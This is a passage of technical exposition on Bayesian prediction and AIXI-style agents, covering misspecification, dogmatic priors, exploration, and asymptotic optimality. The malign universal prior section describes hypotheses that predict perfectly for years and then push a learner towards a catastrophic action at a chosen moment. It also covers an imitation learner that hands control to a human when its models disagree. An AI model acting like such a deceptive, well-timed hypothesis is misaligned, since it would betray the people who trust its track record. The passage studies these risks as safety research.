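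The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The universal prior is uncomputable, while the civilization lives inside a computable program, so its members can't compute the prior they are supposed to exploit. In Christiano's story, they rely on approximate reasoning and simulations of other civilizations. That may be enough to pick promising targets, but it weakens the claim that they could accurately imitate the right distribution.

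Wyeth, an AIXI researcher, at first rejected the argument that the Solomonoff prior is malign but came to find it coherent. Solomonoff induction treats the learner as an observer outside the world, so it has no built-in expectation that its data come from a computer or a brain. A hypothesis in which a civilization cares only about decision-makers already implies part of that information, so that part doesn't have to be specified separately. Wyeth still considers the premises demanding. The civilization's universe must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals who want different things. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

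Wyeth also argues that the threat should shrink over time. A hypothesis must specify the moment of intervention, and fewer than 2^k moments have descriptions shorter than k bits. Moments with short descriptions therefore become rare, and a learner that passes them unharmed shifts weight away from the rival hypotheses. But as with the zeros, the complexity of the next such moment grows extremely slowly, so the learner may have to allow for interference for many years.

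Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that a more general argument works without Solomonoff induction. If so, changing the prior might not remove the problem. Christiano's own claim was about the true universal prior and systems that reason about it. Cohen and Hutter report that he considers the argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI people will actually build.

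### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

A learner can guard against a well-timed error without identifying which hypotheses are malign. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and hands control to the demonstrator when its leading models disagree.

The imitator keeps a posterior over possible demonstrator policies and ranks them by weight. A policy counts as a leading model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all policies ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives it:

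P(imitator takes a) = min π(a | history), over the leading models π

These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

If the true policy is among the leading models, the minimum probability those models assign to an action can't exceed the true probability, so the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A malign model that predicts perfectly for years and then assigns high probability to a terrible action can only trigger a request for help. It can't make the imitator take the action, because the true policy's probability for it is close to zero.

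Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays among the leading models forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also limit the imitator's requests for help. If θ is the probability of a request at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A|·α^(−3)·(24/w + 12).

The requests may continue forever, but they must become rarer. The paper uses these results to derive a limit on the probability of any event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, provided the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it.

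The limit on requests for help is extremely loose. In the paper's toy example, an imitator recommends restaurants to three clients, choosing among 531,441 models with α = 10^(−14). With equal prior weights, the chance of ever dropping the true model is below one in 100 million, but the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average and no client left. This is encouraging, but the true demonstrator was in the class by construction. Cohen and colleagues call the need to include the true demonstrator a main weakness, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly.

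### When every hypothesis is wrong

An exchange in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of an AI safety podcast, gives a simple example. A learner is certain that every odd-numbered bit is an independent fair coin toss, but only a third of those bits are ones. The learner therefore assigns probability zero to the long-run frequency that actually occurs. Absolute continuity fails, so the proof that the learner's beliefs merge with the truth no longer applies.

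Part of the convergence proof survives. M is a sum over hypotheses, so it still dominates each of them, and for any hypothesis ν with weight w(ν)

expected error of M ≤ expected error of ν + ln(1/w(ν)),

where both errors are total relative entropy from the true source. The learner does nearly as well as its best hypothesis by this measure, but the best hypothesis may go on making errors. Predicting one half when the truth is one third costs about 0.057 a step. After a million odd-numbered bits the total is about 57,000, and it keeps growing.

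If the true world is not in the class, the learner may never settle on a best available model. Suppose the data come from a fair coin, but the learner considers only two models, in which the probability of heads is 1/3 or 2/3. If it starts with equal weights, each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, there is a better than 90 per cent chance that the learner favours one of the two models by at least 1,000 to 1. But as the tosses continue, the lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so the learner keeps becoming almost certain of one wrong model and then of the other.

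A learner can fail even when one model in its class is clearly best. Peter Grünwald and John Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a classification problem with a countable set of models. The Bayesian classifier's error rate stays above that of the best classifier in the set by a fixed margin, however much data arrives.

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It*, Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen (2017) found similar behaviour in ordinary linear regression. Their learner assumed equal noise at every data point, but some points had no noise. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and more complicated models, even though the class contained a simple model with the correct regression line.

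The surviving inequality holds in both cases. It bounds the relative entropy of the mixture, and a mixture of bad models can have lower relative entropy than any single model in the class. The posterior can therefore favour models that do badly on the measure people care about, such as the number of misclassified cases. To correct this, Grünwald and van Ommen raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power below one, chosen from the data, so that each observation changes the weights less. This worked well in their experiments. A learner needs some correction of this kind if its designers want it to find the best of several wrong models.

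### Neth's dilemma

No computer can run the predictor built on the universal class, which seems to avoid misspecification by including everything computable. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2022) argues that two replies its defenders rely on conflict. They answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of machine by saying that all such priors converge, and the objection that the prior is uncomputable by saying that computers can approximate it. Neth shows that the approximations need not converge.

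His proof uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor p, it builds a sequence that starts with 0. Each later symbol is 1 if p gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. A program can produce this sequence by running p. After the first symbol, p never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero. Every computable predictor therefore excludes some computable world.

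Different approximations can exclude different worlds. Two of them may then fail to be absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and the theorem guaranteeing that they come to agree no longer applies. Neth cites Nielsen and Stewart's (2018) result that if one predictor is not absolutely continuous with respect to another, it must assign positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they receive the same data. A designer could allow only approximations that exclude the same worlds, but that would add an assumption about the world that Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid.

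Anyone with the learner's code and enough computing power to run it can produce Putnam's sequence, so an opponent could do so deliberately.

A commenter on Wyeth's post defends a more modest predictor, which considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its error is still bounded relative to every program within those limits, which may be all that an engineer needs. But as another commenter replied, the time limit will usually exclude a full simulation of our universe, so the true world is again outside the class. The guarantee then depends on how well some short, fast program predicts the data, which no theorem about the learner can establish.

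### Models that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to weaken the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly right. A hypothesis in their theory is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any weighted average of two members also belongs to the set. Such a hypothesis can describe the even-numbered bits exactly and allow any behaviour on the odd-numbered ones, whereas an ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability for every event. It is correct if the true distribution lies in the set, so the source in the AXRP example does not refute it.

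An agent can't average over outcomes to which it gives no single probability. It judges each policy by the worst case in the set C and chooses the policy with the best worst case:

max over policies π of [min over P in C of the expected reward of π under P]

If the agent can bet on either kind of bit, it will bet on the even-numbered ones, which it knows something about, and decline any bet that could lose money on the odd-numbered ones. In the example with two levers, if a hypothesis describes only the left lever, the worst case for pulling right is zero, so the agent pulls left.

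Kosoy (2024) proves a regret bound for a simple version of this setting in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. In each round the agent pulls one of several arms. Each arm has a fixed set of outcome distributions, unknown to the agent, and an adversary may choose any distribution from that set each time. Linear equations with unknown coefficients define these sets, and the agent knows a class of hypotheses that contains the correct ones. Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret after N rounds grows roughly as √N, ignoring logarithmic factors, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

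The benchmark for this regret is the reward that the best arm guarantees against the adversary, which may be well below what an informed agent could earn in the actual world. If the true sets are very wide, the guaranteed reward may be so low that the bound is of little use. The class must still contain a correct description, though a partial one is enough. The theorem also assumes that every round offers the same arms with the same sets, whatever the agent did before, so no pull can do lasting damage. It therefore does not cover the right lever in world B, which ends all later reward.

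## Proofs about a Bayesian agent that acts: AIXI

Outside such bandit problems, one action can change everything an agent observes later. Hutter's AIXI is the best-known extension of Solomonoff's learner to this setting. The convergence theorem still applies to its predictions for the actions it takes, but not for the actions it doesn't take, and AIXI has to compare the two whenever it chooses.

### Planning with the universal mixture

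Write a for an action and e for a percept, which is an observation together with its reward. An environment ν gives a probability ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) to a sequence of percepts when the agent takes the actions after the double bar. The environment responds to the actions but doesn't predict them. The universal mixture for an acting agent is

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν))·ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

where the sum covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in this mixture:

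π* = argmax over π of V(π, ξ).

V(π, ξ) is the expected discounted reward of π when ξ supplies the percepts. If several policies tie, any of them counts as AIXI.

For an agent that lives for two steps and doesn't discount, the first action is the one that attains the outer maximum in

max over a₁ Σ max over a₂ Σ (r₁ + r₂)·ξ(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂).

The outer sum runs over e₁ and the inner one over e₂. Working backwards, the agent finds the best second action for every possible first action and percept, then picks the first action with the best average result. Since a₂ can depend on e₁, the plan takes into account what the agent will have learned from e₁. Each further step in the agent's life adds another choice of action and another sum over percepts.

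*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents AIXI partly as a definition of the problem of artificial intelligence. Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has stated that task exactly. AIXI is uncomputable, but Hutter also constructs a computable version that outperforms, by his own ordering of intelligence, every agent limited to program length l and computation time t. This version needs time of the order of t·2^l, so for programs of 100 bits it takes about 10^30 times as long as the agents it outperforms.

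### The case for AIXI

Hutter claims there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". AIXI has no adjustable parameters and assumes only that the environment is computable, whereas most reinforcement learning methods require a fixed set of states or an environment that doesn't change over time.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group largely from Google DeepMind that includes Hutter, restate the case more carefully in *From AGI to ASI*. They treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. They write that no other agent gets a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. AIXI also inherits the data efficiency of Solomonoff induction, which has the lowest total prediction error on average over all computable environments.

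AIXI explores without needing a special rule. Useful information raises the reward it can expect later, so its planner already values actions that are likely to provide such information. Once AIXI is certain enough about its environment, it stops exploring. This is sensible if the certainty came from data, but AIXI also stops if the certainty came from its prior.

Genewein and colleagues relate AIXI's two parts, a predictor and a planner, to present systems. They argue that training a large model to predict internet text is a resource-bounded approximation of the universal predictor, and that adding search and planning would give something like AIXI, though they call these arguments incomplete. They also concede that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data from interesting sources as possible. More data would help the agent predict the results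 of an untried action only if some of it showed what follows that action or a similar one.

### What AIXI comes to predict correctly

Let μ be the true environment, assume that it is in the class, and let hₜ be the history that AIXI has produced by acting in μ up to step t. As Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state the theorem,

V(π*, ξ | hₜ) − V(π*, μ | hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

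The left-hand term is the reward AIXI expects from continuing with its own policy, and the right-hand term is the reward that policy will actually earn on average. AIXI also predicts its percepts with a small total error, as Solomonoff's learner does.

The proof needs little beyond the passive case. Once the policy is fixed, every history determines the next action, so ξ and μ both turn into ordinary probability distributions over sequences of percepts. The mixture contains μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), and therefore

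ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ 2^(−K(μ))·μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

This inequality is dominance again, so the limit on total error and the merging of beliefs both follow. Merging covers the whole future under AIXI's policy, including its rewards, so the two values converge. These results hold even though no program can compute AIXI's actions, because the inequality holds for every sequence of actions.

The same argument works for another policy π′ if π′ produced the history. But AIXI's history has no data on what happens after actions that only π′ would take, so the proof does not show that V(π′, ξ | hₜ) approaches V(π′, μ | hₜ). Convergence is therefore guaranteed on-policy but not off-policy, and the agent may reject π′ forever because of an estimate that its data will never correct.

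### The two levers again

The two-lever example shows how this happens to an agent that plans like AIXI. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to world G, where the right lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the left lever gives 0.5, and probability 1 − p to world B, where pulling the right lever is fatal.

With the same discount factor of 0.99, pulling left for ever is worth 50 and pulling right for ever is worth 90p on average. The agent could also pull left k times and then switch, but this is worth

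(1 − 0.99^k)·50 + 0.99^k·90p,

which always lies between the other two values, because the left lever teaches the agent nothing while it waits. So the agent pulls right at once if 0.9p is greater than 0.5, which means p above 5/9, and never pulls right if p is lower. The discount factor drops out of the condition, so a more patient agent doesn't explore any more readily.

| Policy | Value in G | Value in B | Average at p = 0.5 |
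|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always right | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Left once, then right | 89.6 | 0.5 | 45.05 |
| Right once, then left | 50.4 | 0 | 25.2 |

At p = 0.5 the agent pulls left forever. Both worlds give the same probability to everything it sees, so p stays at 0.5. It predicts every next reward correctly and estimates the value of its own policy exactly. But if the world is G, its estimate for the right lever stays at 45 when the true value is 90. No policy has a higher average value over G and B, so the agent hasn't reasoned badly. At p = 0.56 the same rule makes it pull right immediately, despite a 44 per cent chance of ruin.

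The agent doesn't explore because the right lever might be a trap. Suppose that in world B the right lever paid nothing but the left lever kept working. Testing the right lever once would then be worth 90p + 49.5(1 − p), which exceeds 50 when p is above about 1.2 per cent. This supports the claim that a Bayesian planner explores when it expects to gain reward by doing so. That expectation depends heavily on the weight the prior gives to traps, and for every action AIXI could avoid, its class contains an environment in which that action is a trap.

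### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter show that, for almost any policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it by leading AIXI to expect such a trap if it deviates. They scale values between 0 and 1, so pulling left for ever is worth 0.5. Their construction starts from any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small positive number ε.

They define an environment ν that watches what the agent does. While the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. The first time the agent departs from π, ν pays zero reward and goes on paying zero for ever, a state that Leike and Hutter call hell. A program can check whether the agent has followed π, so ν belongs to the class. The new mixture is

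ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ.

The prior ξ′ is still universal, because every environment had a positive weight in the old mixture and multiplying those weights by ε/2 keeps them positive. The weights in ξ′ add up to less than one, which the definition of a universal prior allows. The share of the total weight is 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for the old mixture.

Suppose now that the agent has followed π and has the history h. Its posterior weight for ν is

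½·ν(h) / [½·ν(h) + (ε/2)·ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε),

because ν(h) and ξ(h) are equal for every history that π can produce. The weight is the same after a billion steps as it was at the start. An observer of the planets has the same trouble with two programs that print the same night sky, but there the choice between them affects no prediction anyone will test. Here ν and ξ disagree about what would follow a departure from π, and the agent has to use that disagreement to choose its next action.

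If the agent continues with π, both parts of the mixture give the same value, V(π, ξ | h). If it departs from π, ν gives zero and the old mixture gives at most 1, so the average is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. So π's action is the only optimal one whenever V(π, ξ | h) is greater than ε.

Let π be "always pull left" and let ε be 0.01. The false environment has about 99 per cent of the weight. Even if the old mixture makes it practically certain that the right lever pays 0.9, the agent values that lever at only about 0.009, against about 0.5 for the left. On-policy convergence doesn't change this, because it makes the agent surer that the left lever pays 0.5, which keeps the value of π well above the threshold. The argument would stop guaranteeing that the agent keeps pulling left only if the left lever's expected payoff fell to 0.01 or less.

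Leike and Hutter derive a corollary about imitation from this theorem. For any computable policy π and any margin, some universal prior makes AIXI's value differ from π's by less than that margin in every environment, including uncomputable ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after step 459 carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so for a margin of 0.01 AIXI only has to copy π for 459 steps. The numbers of actions and percepts are finite, so there are finitely many histories of that length. The old mixture gives π a value above zero after each of them, so ε can be set below the smallest of these values. The dogmatic prior then keeps AIXI following π for all 459 steps.

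The policy can be a bad one. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right gets a third of the possible reward. A prior that is dogmatic about this policy makes AIXI do worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter note that this doesn't work on an agent that cares only about the next reward, because the punishment it would expect for deviating comes later. A designer who wanted to use such a prior to make AIXI behave safely would first need a safe computable policy, and could simply run that policy instead.

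### How unusual the bad priors are

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no counterpart to the invariance theorem, which limits how much a change of machine can worsen Solomonoff induction's predictions. They calculate that the machine that defines the dogmatic prior can run ordinary programs using an interpreter of only log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Those 7 bits would raise the limit on a passive learner's total squared error by about 2.4, but in AIXI they can determine what the agent does for its entire lifetime.

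In the other direction, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, of π and of ε to run the dogmatic machine's programs. That description can also be short if π is as simple as "always pull left". One natural remedy is to accept a machine only if it and a trusted reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter reply that this only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of reference machine. They also report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

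The second bad prior, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. It is built on a machine that reads the first m bits of its program as a secret key. At each step, the machine flips the agent's action if that step's key bit is 1, then runs the rest of the program on the result. Under the universal prior, the key bits are random and independent, so whatever the agent does, the action that reaches the program is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can't use what it learns about one key bit to predict the next, so all policies have the same value for those m steps.

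An AIXI with this prior may do anything, depending on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's life and the result fails if the lifetime grows while the machine stays fixed. The dogmatic prior is the more serious problem because it doesn't require a finite lifetime or a long key. The two constructions rule out a guarantee for AIXI that relies only on every computable environment having a positive weight, but they don't prove that AIXI would behave like this with a sensible prior.

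### What is left of optimality

Hutter had also defended AIXI as Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. In a class that contains only G and B, this criterion rules out the policy "right once, then left", which earns 50.4 in G and nothing in B, because "always right" earns 90 in G and also nothing in B.

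Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a policy π′ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in some, the two policies would have to take different actions after some finite history. But the class contains an environment that plays out that history and then gives reward 1 for ever if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and 0 for ever if it isn't. π does better than π′ there, which contradicts the assumption. A program for this environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not. "Right once, then left" is therefore Pareto optimal in this class. In one of the environments, the right lever gives a reward once, and only an agent that goes back to the left lever at the second step gets any reward afterwards.

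A numerical score doesn't single out AIXI either. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its value in the universal mixture. AIXI gets the top score by definition if it uses the same mixture as the test. But the corollary about imitation implies that an AIXI with another universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that under some mixture "do nothing" scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. This agrees with Genewein and colleagues' claim that AIXI is optimal under its prior, but it largely undermines the claim that the agent is unbiased.

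Laurent Orseau had already found a different failure. Leike and Hutter report that he showed in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. In every environment of the class, an asymptotically optimal agent's value approaches the best value still attainable from its current history. The agent at the levers with p = 0.5 fails this test in world G, where its value stays 40 below the best attainable value forever. Orseau also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, and the two positions are consistent because an agent can have the best average over all environments and still fall permanently short in some of them.

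Leike and Hutter attribute the failure to discounting. Because early rewards count most, the agent has to start exploiting its beliefs before it has explored enough to correct the prior's biases. They make an important exception for ergodic Markov decision processes, which have no traps. In these, a Bayesian agent approaches the optimal value if its effective planning horizon grows without limit. In other environments, the usual fix is to add a separate exploration rule, which can make the agent deliberately try dangerous actions.

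### Agents inside their own world

AIXI chooses its actions from outside the environment, and nothing in the environment can rewrite it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares this to a person playing a video game. AIXI is also uncomputable, but its hypotheses are all computable, so a world that contains another AIXI is outside its hypothesis class and realizability fails.

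Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct alternative, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the model must also predict the agent's own actions. They consider an environment that returns each action bit as the reward. For some infinite sequence of actions, the model never settles on this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls towards zero as the sequence grows. The standard mixture can't fail this way, because it treats actions as given and keeps a fixed share of its weight on the correct environment.

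Rescaling the joint model's predictions to add up to one lets the model learn every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. It is not known whether rescaling fixes the failure in stochastic environments. The failure also depends on an adversary choosing the sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build agents of this kind that can satisfy realizability, which they call a grain of truth. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a probability distribution over complete histories that covers the agent's behaviour as well as its surroundings. To secure realizability, they enlarge the hypothesis class until it includes universes that contain such agents. The mixture's predictions about what will actually happen then converge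 to the truth.

Meulemans and colleagues assume much less about untried actions. Their condition, a "grain of uncertainty", is that the mixture gives every finite history a probability above zero, whatever actions it contains. To plan, the agent has to work out what would follow an action, and if the mixture gave that action zero probability, the calculation would divide by zero. They note that it is enough for the class to include one universe in which everything happens uniformly at random. A program can compute that universe, so Solomonoff's mixture satisfies the condition. The condition ensures only that a prediction exists and doesn't require it to be accurate.

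The lever example shows the gap. Suppose an agent of this kind starts with equal weights on two universes. In T, the agent always pulls left and gets 0.5. In R, the lever and the reward are random at each step, with the reward drawn from 0, 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent always pulls left, T is the true universe in both world G and world B, because a universe describes only what happens. Both assumptions then hold, and after 1,000 steps the posterior weight of R is around 10^(−778).

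But T assigns zero probability to the agent pulling the right lever. When the agent considers that action, Bayes' rule eliminates T and leaves only R, which predicts an average reward of about 0.47 per step from then on. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5, so the agent keeps pulling it forever. The agent judges the right lever only by R, a hypothesis it has almost rejected, and would do so whether the lever was safe or fatal.

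Meulemans and colleagues describe the same danger in their review of earlier work on games by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Bayesian players can settle into policies that are best responses to false beliefs, as long as actual play never contradicts those beliefs. In a repeated game where everyone knows their own rewards and sees every move, this does little harm, because some ordinary Nash equilibrium produces the same play. This equivalence no longer holds when players have to learn what rewards their actions bring. A player may then believe that any change of policy would bring catastrophically low reward, so it never changes and never sees the evidence that could prove it wrong.

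## Proofs about agents that explore everything

A Bayesian agent may settle for the left lever forever. Leike reports that Orseau called this the good enough effect. Several later agents explore so persistently that their behaviour provably approaches the best still possible in every computable world. But because they try everything, they also try actions that can destroy them.

### Strong and weak optimality

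Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave the goal two precise forms. Let Vₜ be the agent's value at step t, and let V*ₜ be the best value any policy could still attain from the same history. Both are again scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

V*ₜ − Vₜ → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall over the agent's life so far tends to zero:

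(1/t)·[(V*₁ − V₁) + … + (V*ₜ − Vₜ)] → 0.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with two levers. One always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 bad pulls in its first million steps, and its average shortfall tends to zero, so it meets the weak standard in this environment. It fails the strong standard because, with a discount factor of 0.99, its value is at least 0.01 below the best at each of those steps, and the bad pulls continue forever.

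Leike and colleagues also use a third standard, optimality in mean, which requires the expected shortfall at step t to approach zero. An agent that meets it can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the probability of making one at step t approaches zero. Under weak optimality, the share of steps with such mistakes must approach zero instead.

### What no policy can do

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. Suppose that moving up always pays 0.5 and moving down pays nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of downward moves, because every such run costs it value. Now consider a second world that is identical until that time, but where 29 downward moves in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every downward move from then on. The policy never makes such a run, so it gets the same rewards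 in both worlds and acts the same way. In the second world, its value stays at least 0.25 below the best forever. (The figure of 29 is for a discount factor of 0.99.)

This argument can fail for a policy that makes random choices. If the policy explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores less and less often but never stops, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

Computability is a harder obstacle. For any computable deterministic policy, one can write an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy is about to take, much as Putnam's sequence defeats a predictor. So no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. A growing planning horizon can also be an obstacle. If an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, exploring far enough ahead takes up a fixed share of its life. Lattimore and Hutter give a discount function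 of this kind for which no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal.

With ordinary discounting, a weakly optimal policy does exist for deterministic environments. It keeps a list of all the environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about log t random actions. That comes to roughly a hundred exploratory steps in the first million. The bursts have to get longer because reaching a reward may take a long sequence of actions.

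### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one environment at random using the posterior weights and acts as if it were the true one. In Leike and colleagues' version, the agent follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward it was planning for, then draws again.

In the two-lever example, with equal weights on G and B, the agent draws G half the time and pulls the right lever. If it draws B, it pulls the left one for several hundred steps and learns nothing, so its next draw has the same odds. The chance that it hasn't pulled the right lever after ten draws is 1 in 1,024, whereas a Bayesian planner with the same beliefs never pulls it.

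The proof of optimality starts from the fact that the true environment μ keeps a posterior weight above some positive number. The agent therefore draws μ again and again and keeps collecting data on μ's best policy. It also draws environments that promise too much, and what happens next contradicts them. Let ρ be an environment the agent is still likely to draw late in its life, and write π_μ and π_ρ for the best policies in μ and ρ. By then, μ and ρ agree about the value of each of these policies to within a small number δ, so

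V(π_μ, μ) ≤ V(π_μ, ρ) + δ ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) + δ ≤ V(π_ρ, μ) + 2δ.

The middle step holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. The policy the agent follows is therefore within 2δ of the best one in the true environment.

This argument requires the world model to be accurate only about policies that are best in some environment the agent still considers plausible. Suppose a third lever paid 0.1 in some environments and 0.3 in others, but always less than the left lever. An agent using Thompson sampling would never pull it, so it would never learn which amount it paid. Leike and colleagues note more generally that the agent explores only optimal policies, so in some classes of environments it does not learn to predict the results of other actions.

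They prove optimality in mean and show that strong optimality fails. In their counterexample, a better path might open at any time, so the agent keeps checking for it and loses at least a fixed amount of value each time. They leave weak optimality open, although *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) credits them with proving it.

An agent that is optimal in the limit can lose a lot of reward early on. In an example with 1,001 levers, the first gives a reward of 0.999, one unknown lever gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayesian planner stays with the first lever and loses a total of 1 compared with always pulling the best lever. By Leike and colleagues' formula, Thompson sampling loses about 500 while it looks for the best lever.

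### BayesExp and Inq

Two other agents explore to learn, whether or not they expect the knowledge to increase their reward. They measure what they learn by information gain, the relative entropy between their posterior after an experience and their posterior before it.

BayesExp tracks both the reward and the information it expects to gain, according to *AIXIjs* (2017), a description of a software demonstration by John Aslanides. If the expected information gain is above a threshold, the agent explores for a whole planning horizon. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would. The threshold shrinks towards zero over time.

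BayesExp requires a prior with finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn about which environment it is in, and its bursts of exploration become rarer. Whenever the agent isn't exploring, it expects little information from any plan, so the environments that still have weight must give nearly the same predictions for every plan. The world model is then approximately right about all action sequences, including those the agent doesn't intend to carry out.

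In the two-lever example, BayesExp learns nothing from pulling the left lever, so the information it expects to gain from the right lever stays the same while the threshold falls. Even if the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in world B, it expects to gain about 0.011 bits by pulling the right lever, and it will do so once the threshold drops below that amount.

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, replaces the threshold with a probability. For every length m, it finds the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain, IG, and takes the plan's first action with probability

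min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η·IG},

where η is a constant. At each later step it may carry on with a plan it began earlier, with the same probability, so completing an m-step plan takes m separate random choices. Cohen and colleagues designed it this way because an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would see its value plummet infinitely often. With η = 1 and equal weights on G and B, Inq pulls right with a probability of at least one half at every step until it has done so.

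The proof that Inq is strongly optimal rests on an identity. The information an agent expects to gain from a plan equals the average relative entropy between each environment's predictions for that plan and the mixture's predictions, weighted by the posterior. The true environment keeps a positive weight, so if even the most informative m-step plan offers almost nothing, the mixture must be nearly right about every m-step plan. Finite entropy ensures that this happens. If ρₜ is the probability of starting the most informative m-step plan at step t, then

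E[Σ ρₜ^(m+1)] ≤ m·η·(entropy of the prior)/w(μ).

Since the right-hand side is finite, ρₜ tends to zero, so for every fixed m, the world model's predictions converge to the truth for all plans of length m. The theorem requires a bounded planning horizon, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an ever-growing horizon can be strongly optimal. Inq is uncomputable, and they say the same is true of any policy that is strongly optimal in all computable environments.

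| Agent | Optimality proved | What its world model becomes accurate about |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | none of these | the results of its own policy |
| Thompson sampling | in mean | the results of policies that are best in some environment it still draws |
| BayesExp | weak, if its horizon grows more slowly than time | all action sequences, approximately, whenever it isn't exploring |
| Inq | strong, if its horizon is bounded | all plans of any fixed length |

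BayesExp and Inq have the off-policy accuracy that AIXI lacks, but the theorems guarantee it only in the limit, and only for what can still follow from the agent's current history. In world B, Inq learns exactly what every lever does by pulling the right-hand one.

### Why the agent destroys itself

The two-lever example proves a small version of the general result. A policy that is asymptotically optimal in both worlds must eventually pull the right lever with probability 1 in G, since otherwise its value might stay 0.4 below the best forever. Until the first such pull, every reward is 0.5 in both worlds, so the policy behaves the same way in both. It therefore also pulls the right lever with probability 1 in B, where the pull ends all reward.

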